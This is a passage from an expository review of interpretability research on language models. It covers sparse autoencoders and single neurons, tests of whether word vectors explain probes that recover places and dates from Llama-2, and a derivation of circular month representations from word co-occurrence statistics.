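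These results are more relevant to whether SAEs are useful than to whether language models have concepts. A linear probe and an SAE use the same activations, so if the probe does better, the activations contained the information and the SAE represented it poorly. The main reason to train an SAE is to find concepts that nobody thought to label, which a supervised method can't do.

Some of the field has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the past year towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons concern the need to investigate and monitor misbehaving models, not the random baselines.

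### Single neurons as a simpler unit

Interpreting the language model's own neurons would be simpler than using an SAE, which is a second network with its own training and errors. Most of each transformer layer's weights belong to a multi-layer perceptron. Each neuron in its hidden layer adds a fixed vector to the token's activation, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. Researchers had largely stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic argued for SAEs in 2023 for this reason.

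In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples of tangled neurons. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative firing separately. He does not yet understand the other 2% to 4%.

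According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began by detecting one thing and expanded to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the letters and the phrase were unrelated.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on how much weak firing one counts and on what counts as one job. That leaves a lot of room for judgement, because with a neuron like the "iy" one, almost any two uses could seem related after the fact. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Another sceptic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers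 understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion paper released in November, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the model's experts raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a language model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages where the neuron fires.

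The 95% is open to the same objection as the SAE scores, because text that activates a neuron responding to a single word would also be easy to tell from random text. Two other results are harder to explain that way. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong firings with values predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the maximum that could be undone. This connects the description to the model's own predictions, which detection and fuzzing don't do. They also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

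It is less clear whether neurons are as sparse in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had kept. The number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons, so following one prediction through a large model would still require reading a great many of them.

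Comparisons between neurons and SAEs also give mixed results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents. In *SAEBench*, however, SAE latents scored significantly higher than neurons on automated descriptions. These findings are compatible, since a model could use few neurons for each prediction even if the inputs that activate them are hard to summarise.

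In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest that neurons have been hard to interpret partly because researchers described what activates them rather than what they add to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

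A neuron can have one clear function and still track a word rather than a concept. The "John" neuron is easy to understand, but it would be a stretch to call it a concept, since the two Johns share only a name.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with simpler detectors of harmful text. The neurons, which they chose without training on labelled examples, generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels.

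## Places and dates that word statistics recover without a language model

Unlike random networks, static word embeddings can test whether word associations explain a probe's score. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) took the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had used with Llama-2 and fitted the same kind of probe to averaged word vectors. The vectors accounted for about half the variation in where the places are and when the people died. Llama-2 did much better, so whether it learned more than word associations depends on what explains its extra accuracy.

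### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

The worldwide places were one of six datasets on which Gurnee and Tegmark based their claim that language models form coherent representations of the real world. These are the $R^2$ scores of their linear probes on names left out of training:

| Dataset | Names | Probe predicts | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
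| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date, 1950–2020 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010–2020 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small neural networks did little or no better than linear probes. Asking the model for a place's coordinates barely changed the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them.

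Gurnee and Tegmark also tried to rule out that the probe was only identifying each place's country. They left one country out of the training data, then tested the probe on places in that country. They measured proximity error, the share of all places' predicted locations that are closer to a place's true location than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70b, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. When one century was left out of the data on historical figures, the error barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.119.

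The probes placed countries left out of their training data in roughly the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map, because features for larger regions could produce the same result. A feature for West Africa, for example, would put Ghana in roughly the right area even if the probe had never been trained on a place in Ghana.

Gurnee and Tegmark's other main evidence came from single neurons. They looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some that track location or date by themselves. In Llama-2-7b, fixing one of the date-tracking neurons at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Gurnee and Tegmark considered these neurons very strong evidence that the model has learned spatial and temporal features and uses them.

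Word vectors can't test that claim, since they don't produce text. But the experiments don't clearly favour coordinates over associations. When Gurnee and Tegmark switched off one space neuron, the ten predictions that worsened most were all about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. Switching off another worsened several predictions of the word "Europe", as in "one of the oldest cities in Europe". Switching off a neuron for tropical climates or for European things would presumably have much the same effect.

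### City maps from newspapers and word vectors

Researchers had been extracting maps from word counts for years. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) applied latent semantic analysis (LSA) to samples of 3 to 5 million words from each of three American newspapers. They computed the cosine between the LSA vectors for each pair of 50 large American cities, then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane, with similar ones close together. One axis correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44.

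These correlations are modest. Students in Memphis who marked the same cities on a blank sheet reached 0.81 and 0.83. However, multidimensional scaling uses no coordinates, while a probe is trained on thousands of them. Scaling therefore doesn't determine which direction is north, and its map may come out upside down.

The method also worked with raw counts of how often two city names occur within a few words of each other, but this required a corpus about 250,000 times larger. A later study, *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, controlled co-occurrence experimentally and found that traditional word-statistics models reproduce a map only when place names occur together directly.

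Word vectors predict locations much more accurately when a regression is trained on known coordinates. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, fitted regressions from word2vec vectors to database entries for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. For countries, they predicted latitude and longitude better than any other numeric attribute. For cities left out of training, distances between predicted locations correlated with real distances at 0.88, while the similarity of the raw vectors correlated with real distances at only 0.45 in absolute value.

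The regression predicted international calling codes well, because neighbouring countries tend to have similar ones. It did worse than a constant guess on numeric country codes, which roughly follow alphabetical order. It also wrongly placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, perhaps because people write about them much as they write about the Seychelles.

How accurately cities can be located depends a good deal on the choice of word vectors. *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) compared many kinds on 316 test cities. LSA did best, with a median error of 1,159 km. A GloVe model trained on 6 billion words had a median error of 2,116 km, and random vectors were off by 10,422 km. The worst errors mostly came from cities that share a name with someone or something more famous, such as Kobe with the basketball player Kobe Bryant and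 Bismarck with the German chancellor.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared word2vec with language models directly, using 3,527 cities. They scored each probe by how far its average error fell below that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates:

$$1 - \frac{\text{error with real coordinates}}{\text{error with shuffled coordinates}}.$$

Liétard and colleagues concluded that modern language models did not encode much more geography than word2vec, although the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones. With a small neural network probe, word2vec scored 0.67, and the best language model, the large version of BERT, scored 0.59. With a linear probe, BERT scored 0.56 and word2vec scored 0.50. GPT-2 did worst with both probes.

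Gurnee and Tegmark said that earlier studies of word vectors covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.88 that Gupta and colleagues reported. They had a better answer to Liétard and colleagues, whose largest model had about 345 million parameters, roughly a two-hundredth as many as Llama-2-70b. Llama-2's much higher scores suggest that size mattered. But Gurnee and Tegmark did not test word vectors on their own data, so they could not tell how much of the 0.91 required a language model.

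### The same names with averaged word vectors

Barenholtz made that comparison for two of the six datasets, the places worldwide and the historical figures. He averaged the vectors for the words in each name and fit a ridge regression, using the original split of names into training and test sets. He also probed Llama-2-7B, closely reproducing the published scores, and Pythia-2.8B.

The table shows $R^2$ for each representation on the same test names, with latitude before longitude. The "input embeddings" are Llama-2's token embeddings, averaged over the tokens in each name.

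| Representation | Places | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, input embeddings | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |

Much of what a probe finds is therefore available from the words in a name. Some names make this easy because they include a state or province. About a quarter of the worldwide places originally came with one, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front of the name, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

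Barenholtz also found less obvious clues by looking for ordinary words whose similarity to a place's name rises or falls with the place's latitude or longitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to American universities such as "Purdue". Names of southern places were closer to "dengue" and "Mozambican". For some of these words, similarity had a correlation of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude.

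Llama-2's input embeddings do about as well as static word vectors, but the rest of the network raises $R^2$ by about 0.3. Compressing Llama-2's activations to 300 dimensions, as many as the word vectors have, lowers $R^2$ by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the larger number of dimensions doesn't explain the gain.

### How far sorting by country can get

Barenholtz's main argument is about what $R^2$ measures. Latitude varies both between countries and between places in the same country. Let $\eta^2$ be the share of the variation that is between countries. A predictor that is given each place's true country and guesses the average location of that country's training places has an $R^2$ close to $\eta^2$. On these data, its $R^2$ is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The equivalent predictor for year of death, which is given the century, has an $R^2$ of 1.00 after rounding.

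Position within countries accounts for only about 4% of the variation in latitude. Llama-2's predictions have a correlation of 0.35 with latitude within countries, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. But even with ideal scaling, a correlation of 0.35 explains only about 12% of that 4%, which adds 0.005 to $R^2$. Nearly all of the gap in $R^2$ between 0.47 and 0.88 must therefore come from putting places in or near the right country.

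For longitude, the within-country correlations are 0.23 for Llama-2 and 0.05 for GloVe. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country raises $R^2$ from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though this discards all differences within countries.

Barenholtz concludes that the language models outperform word statistics mostly at sorting places by country and people by century, which richer word associations could be expected to improve. Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people from one century share events and vocabulary. A map or timeline should also order items within these groups, where the language models do only modestly better than word statistics.

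This is persuasive for places but much less so for dates. Within centuries, no representation's predictions had a correlation above about 0.12 with the year of death. But the probes' median errors are 95 years for Llama-2, 133 for Pythia and 175 for GloVe, and even a real timeline with errors that large would produce low correlations within centuries.

How badly can be estimated. Suppose that a probe reads a true but blurry timeline, that its errors are equally large everywhere, and that it shrinks its predictions towards the average just enough to minimise squared error. Its correlation within groups should then be about

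$$r = \sqrt{\frac{R^2(1-\eta^2)}{R^2(1-\eta^2) + (1-R^2)}}.$$

In the fraction, the numerator is the real variation within groups that the predictions capture, and $1-R^2$ reflects the noise. For year of death, $\eta^2$ is 0.996. The table gives the value from this formula, followed by the correlation that Barenholtz found:

| Representation | Year of death | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
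| GloVe | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 |

For dates, the low correlations within centuries are almost exactly what a timeline with equally large errors throughout would produce, so they are not evidence that the models merely sort people into centuries. This doesn't favour the language models, because GloVe's correlations match just as well. For places, every representation does worse within countries than a map with equally large errors everywhere would, which supports Barenholtz's reading. Llama-2 falls short by the smallest proportion. The calculation is rough because real errors aren't uniform and countries differ enormously in size.

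### Removing the country from the activations

Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the word vectors. For Llama-2, the probe's $R^2$ on coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the type of word vector. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions had almost no effect. So most of the information the probe used in Llama-2 is also in word vectors, but that shared information could be only which country each place is in.

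He therefore removed everything that a linear map could predict from the country alone. $R^2$ dropped to 0.01 or less. He then trained a new probe on what remained and measured how well it ordered places within countries:

| Llama-2-7B activations | Latitude, within countries | Longitude, within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Country removed | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Country and other word-vector information removed | 0.46 | 0.39 |
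| Country and random directions removed | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The correlations went up in the second row. A probe trained on complete activations is fitted to reduce the total squared error, nearly all of which is between countries. With the country information removed, the new probe could fit the differences within countries. Llama-2's activations evidently contain much more about position within countries than 0.35 and 0.23 suggest, and most of it remains after removing what the word vectors share. The original probe orders places poorly within countries, but this result weakens the claim that Llama-2 does too. The experiment covered only the two language models, so it doesn't show how much GloVe would improve with the same treatment.

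For year of death, Llama-2's correlation within centuries was 0.13 after removing the century and 0.03 after also removing the word-vector information. The word vectors therefore also contained most of the little information that the probe recovered about order within centuries.

Gurnee and Tegmark's other datasets also suggest that a probe can find finer detail when that is all it is trained on. A probe on Llama-2-7b scored 0.80 on places in the United States, where sorting by country is useless, and 0.79 on songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. But the probe might be sorting places by state instead of by country. It might also be dating works by their creators, since titles came with the name of an artist, author or director, and most creators work for only a few decades. Barenholtz did not test word vectors on these datasets. Doing so would show whether the language model's lead is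 larger or smaller at a finer scale.

### Vectors for a known place or person

An averaged word vector doesn't distinguish between places or people that share a name, such as Georgia or Henry. To measure how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. Training adjusts an article's vector to predict the articles it is linked with and the words around links to it. The vector is still fixed and based on co-occurrence, but it represents one particular place or person.

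These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The results below cover only test names that have a vector, which are somewhat easier for every representation.

| Representation | Places, $R^2$ | Places, median error | Year of death, $R^2$ | Year of death, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
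| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia's $R^2$ on places, and their $R^2$ on dates is close enough to Llama-2's that the difference could be chance. This is good evidence that a high $R^2$ does not require a network to process the name, provided that something else has already linked the name to the entity it refers to.

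The entity vectors match Pythia only on $R^2$. Pythia's median error on places is less than half theirs. Because $R^2$ squares the errors, a few enormous ones can lower it sharply. Pythia may sometimes confuse a place with one on another continent, which would produce such an error, and still be much more precise on a typical name.

Barenholtz calls the entity vectors an existence proof that fixed associations can carry most of the information the probe reads. He doesn't present them as a fair competitor to Llama-2. Each vector is already assigned to a particular place or person, while Llama-2 has to infer the identity from the name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of most of the place data.

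### Continents and periods left out of training

With a random split, almost every test place is in a country that also appears in the probe's training data. Barenholtz also trained on four continents and tested on the fifth, leaving out each in turn, and did the same with five periods of history. He pooled the predictions for all the held-out groups before computing $R^2$. A negative $R^2$ means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the overall average.

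| Representation | Places, random split | Places, continent missing | Year of death, random split | Year of death, period missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | −0.52 / −0.89 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| word2vec | 0.56 / 0.60 | −0.40 / −0.94 | 0.43 | −0.16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 / 0.79 | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

None of the methods generalises well to a continent missing from the training data. The entity vectors also failed, scoring −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark got a more encouraging result by leaving out one country at a time, but this usually keeps the country's neighbours in the training data.

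The probe's failure on a continent left out of its training data is evidence against a finished world map that can be read off the activations, but it doesn't rule out a map of some other kind. Without the Americas, the probe has to predict longitudes farther west than nearly any it was trained on, and its median error there is 152 degrees for Llama-2. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 in the Pacific. If a model represented positions on a globe, a linear probe for longitude could fit four continents and still be badly wrong about the fifth. Konkol and colleagues avoided the jump by predicting points on a sphere in three dimensions, which would be a better target for this test.

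Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the model's coordinate system is a mesh of reference points at several scales, which a probe has to learn to translate into latitude and longitude. A mesh like this might not extrapolate either. But it also somewhat resembles the hierarchy of regional features that they could not rule out, and it isn't obvious what experiment would distinguish the two.

The language models have a small advantage on dates. When one of the three middle periods was left out of training, Llama-2's median errors were between 97 and 133 years, compared with 156 to 183 for GloVe. Llama-2's probe therefore usually places people from an unseen period near the right gap in the timeline, but not precisely within it. Each period lasts a little over 200 years, so always guessing the midpoint of the correct period would typically be off by about 55 years. Llama-2's median errors rose to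 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest, which require predicting beyond the range of the training data.

### Larger models and other tests

The largest model that Barenholtz tested has 7 billion parameters, and he says that larger ones may contain more than coarse sorting or generalise better to missing groups. In Gurnee and Tegmark's tests, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised $R^2$ by only 0.03 for places worldwide, where little improvement was possible, but from 0.22 to 0.36 within New York City. The larger model may have a finer map. But it may instead know more about obscure schools and bridges, and when a whole borough was missing from training, its proximity error was 0.43, close to the 0.5 of random guessing.

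Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack world models. He did no interventions, so his comparisons can't show whether a model uses the information a probe can read. He recommends that researchers report any decoding result alongside the result from static embeddings on the same items, and describe the size and kind of any advantage. The most useful items would be those whose true location or date differs from what the words in their names suggest. He has applied the same comparison to claims about emotion and pain, discussed below.

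New claims about time and place still appear without this baseline. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used commercial models that turn a text into a single vector. They took some early and some late texts, subtracted one group's vectors from the other's to get a time axis, and ranked the remaining texts along it. The texts included State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 and several years of news. Their control, an axis built from randomly chosen texts, tests whether the ordering is noise but not whether vocabulary alone could produce it. The models they list include no static word vectors, although they cite early work that dated Dutch documents from the frequencies of single words.

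Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested newer models separately on remembering places and generalising to new ones. They trained three models, with 9 to 20 billion parameters, to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from Airbnb listings, leaving out some regions of each city. Models that received coordinates as ordinary text were best at recalling descriptions of places in the training data. In the regions left out, models did better with a numerical encoding designed to give nearby places similar vectors.

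Before this training, two of the three models wrote descriptions that matched the real ones less well than a description picked at random from the training data. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models knew little about the geography of the two cities. That conclusion may be too harsh, because the scores measure similarity of wording and meaning, and a random Airbnb description is already written in the style of the real ones.

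## Circles of months and lines of years predicted from co-occurrence

Static word vectors contain rough maps and timelines, but a baseline score doesn't explain how they got there. One clue is that language models' vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives this circle, and related shapes for years and places, from how often words occur together. If the derivation is right, a model can learn the shape of the calendar from word statistics alone. That wouldn't settle the harder question of whether the model has a concept of the calendar.

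### Circles inside language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea that a model stores every concept along a single direction. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt a model's activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. In GPT-2, they found one group in which the days of the week formed a circle in order, another in which the months did, and a third in which the years of the twentieth century did. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

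Engels and colleagues first spotted these three groups by eye. The three groups also ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on a score for two-dimensional structures that don't split into simpler ones.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) also reported circular arrangements. Gurnee et al. (2025) studied how a model decides when to break a line of text and found a related shape, a single rippled curve, for quantities that don't repeat.

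### From word counts to a circle

Karkada and colleagues start with word embeddings, which depend only on which words occur together. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their separate frequencies. Their normalised co-occurrence is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

This is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance predicts. It is close to PMI with natural logarithms but always stays between −2 and 2.

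An eigenvector of $M$ is a list of numbers, one per word, that only gets rescaled when multiplied by $M$. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Karkada and others showed earlier that word2vec approximately learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each word's coordinates are its entries in those eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

Suppose that, after allowing for how common each month's name is, two months' co-occurrence depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January is then as strongly associated with March as June is with August. Each row of the months' part of $M$ is the row above it shifted by one place. Such a matrix is circulant, and sines and cosines are always eigenvectors of it.

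Four seasons are enough to show this. Give each season a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The eigenvectors, before scaling them to length 1, are:

| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
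|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

We can check the cosine pattern by multiplying it by the winter row, which gives $1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.8$. The constant pattern is the same for every season, so it disappears when we centre the vectors by subtracting their average. The cosine and sine patterns are then the strongest, and they place winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63), on a circle in calendar order. The alternating pattern raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues see the same saddle in three-dimensional plots of the months.

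The circle dominates because similarity falls with distance in time, which gives slow waves larger eigenvalues than fast ones. Symmetry alone wouldn't produce it. If neighbouring seasons had a similarity of 0.2 and opposite ones 0.5, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.1 and the sine and cosine 0.5 each, so the main contrast would be winter and summer against spring and autumn.

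### Years and linear probes

Years don't wrap around, so their matrix isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved the case where co-occurrence falls exponentially with the gap between two years, as $e^{-\Delta x/\sigma}$, with the whole period rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The embeddings again consist of sines and cosines, but their frequencies no longer fit a whole number of waves into the period. A wave with wavenumber $k$ has the amplitude

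$$a = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k^2}},$$

so slow waves again dominate. The slowest rises over most of the period, and the next has its peak in the middle. Plotting one against the other gives an open, horseshoe-like curve, and the faster waves add the ripples.

This also explains why a linear probe can read a date or a location. A position on a calendar can be written as a sum of sines, and a linear probe can add up an embedding's waves with any weights. The probe's error comes from the fast waves that the embedding lacks. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for evenly spaced words and an embedding with $r$ components, the best probe's squared error as a share of the total variation shrinks at least as fast as $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is 1 for time and 2 for a map.

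On an idealised calendar, the circle alone predicts the day of the year with an $R^2$ of about 0.61, and the first five pairs of waves give 0.89. Any embedding of words whose co-occurrence falls smoothly with distance should therefore give a high $R^2$, so a high value is not evidence that the model has a dedicated direction for the date.

### How well the predictions match

Karkada and colleagues measured co-occurrence in about 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. Co-occurrence for pairs of months and pairs of years followed the symmetry closely, and the exponential curve fitted well. The predicted shapes appeared in word embeddings from the same text and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed a loop, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. For the 48 contiguous American states, the main components varied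 slowly across the map, as the theory predicts.

"May" sits away from the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. The same happens in Gemma when the prompt is only the month's name, but when the prompt is a sentence about months, the distortion fades from layer to layer. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars.

The comparison with Gemma is mostly visual. The theory predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes but usually not their absolute scale, and Karkada and colleagues chose the parameters for the map of states by inspection. The derivation also covers only word embeddings. A language model that learned the calendar in some other way would presumably put the months on a circle too, so the match shows only that co-occurrence could explain Gemma's circle.

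Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained networks to compress lists of which words occur in a text. These lists contain no word order, but the networks still developed clusters of related words and cyclical structures like those in language models.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrence with each other

If the circle came only from how often months occur together, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the matrix. For every pair of months, they set $P_{ij}$ to $P_iP_j$, which makes the entry in $M$ zero, and they left the months' co-occurrence with other words unchanged. They describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they did not train a language model on filtered text.

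Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, built from a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still arranged the months in a circle in the right order after the edit. The similarities between the month vectors came close to the co-occurrences that the edit had removed.

The months' relations with other words make this possible. In the seasons example, suppose that each season has its own word: "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest". These words have the same pattern of similarities with each other and with the seasons, so "ski" scores 1 with winter, 0.5 with spring and autumn, and 0.2 with summer. If every season-to-season entry in the eight-by-eight matrix is then set to zero, a sine and a cosine share an eigenvalue of about 1.29. They still place the seasons in order on a circle, but its radius is 0.42 instead of 0.63. LSA relates "gears" to "brakes" in the same way, through the words that occur with both.

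To explain the robustness in general, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year, $t$, as a latent variable, a hidden cause that affects what people write. Word $i$ has a typical time $t_i$, and its probability is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1 + g(t - t_i)],$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and falls off on either side. If the words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)],$$

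where $K$ depends only on the time between the two words. The symmetry is then a consequence of the season's influence and needn't be an assumption about months. The important eigenvalues also grow with the number of seasonal words. Deleting the months' co-occurrences changes only 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words it barely affects the leading eigenvectors.

Karkada and colleagues tested this by building embeddings from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the months' own co-occurrences removed. The months still came out in order, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen". They chose seasonal words whose similarity to the months rises and falls over the year, so the selection already used the calendar order that the test recovers. This makes the ten-word result less surprising, but the experiment with the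 full vocabulary didn't need this selection.

### Categories and next-word prediction

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies a similar argument to categories. It uses WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. On average, words that are closer in WordNet's hierarchy occur together more often.

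In a small example, the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" have a similarity of 0.5 within each kingdom and 0.2 between plants and animals. Their similarity matrix has eigenvalues of 1.9 for the constant pattern, 1.1 for plants against animals, and 0.5 each for flower against tree and bird against fish. The broad division has a larger eigenvalue than the fine ones, and Nava and Wyart proved that this also holds for larger binary trees.

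They then sampled such trees from WordNet. For both word embeddings and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score possible next words, the leading components matched the predicted ones substantially better than they did with shuffled labels. The unembedding vectors, like word2vec vectors, are the same in every context, so they are the part of the language model where one would most expect a match.

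Park and other researchers had explained the geometry of categories as useful to the model. If the direction for "animal" is at right angles to the direction that distinguishes birds from other animals, a model can change a representation from bird to fish without changing whether it represents an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in embeddings they built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve.

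Zhao and Thrampoulidis, who linked next-word training to singular value decomposition, also predict that training with a simplified loss learns the patterns with the largest singular values first. They found that a category such as "mammal" tends to correspond to a combination of signs on several patterns rather than to a single pattern. Their result doesn't derive the circle of months, because their table doesn't record how often a word follows a context, and much of December's association with winter depends on that frequency.

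### Whether a statistical origin debunks a concept

The circle could still be a concept even though word counts produce it. A model trained only on text learns everything from the statistics of text, including anything that the strictest critic would accept as a concept. Knowing where a representation came from therefore doesn't settle what it tracks or how the model uses it.

The latent-variable account gives a reason to take the circle seriously. "Ski" and "December" occur together because winter affects what people do and write about, so a method that recovers the order of the months from many such co-occurrences has recovered something about the world. Karkada and colleagues lean towards this view, describing the colour wheels inside language models as a form of perceptual grounding learned from text.

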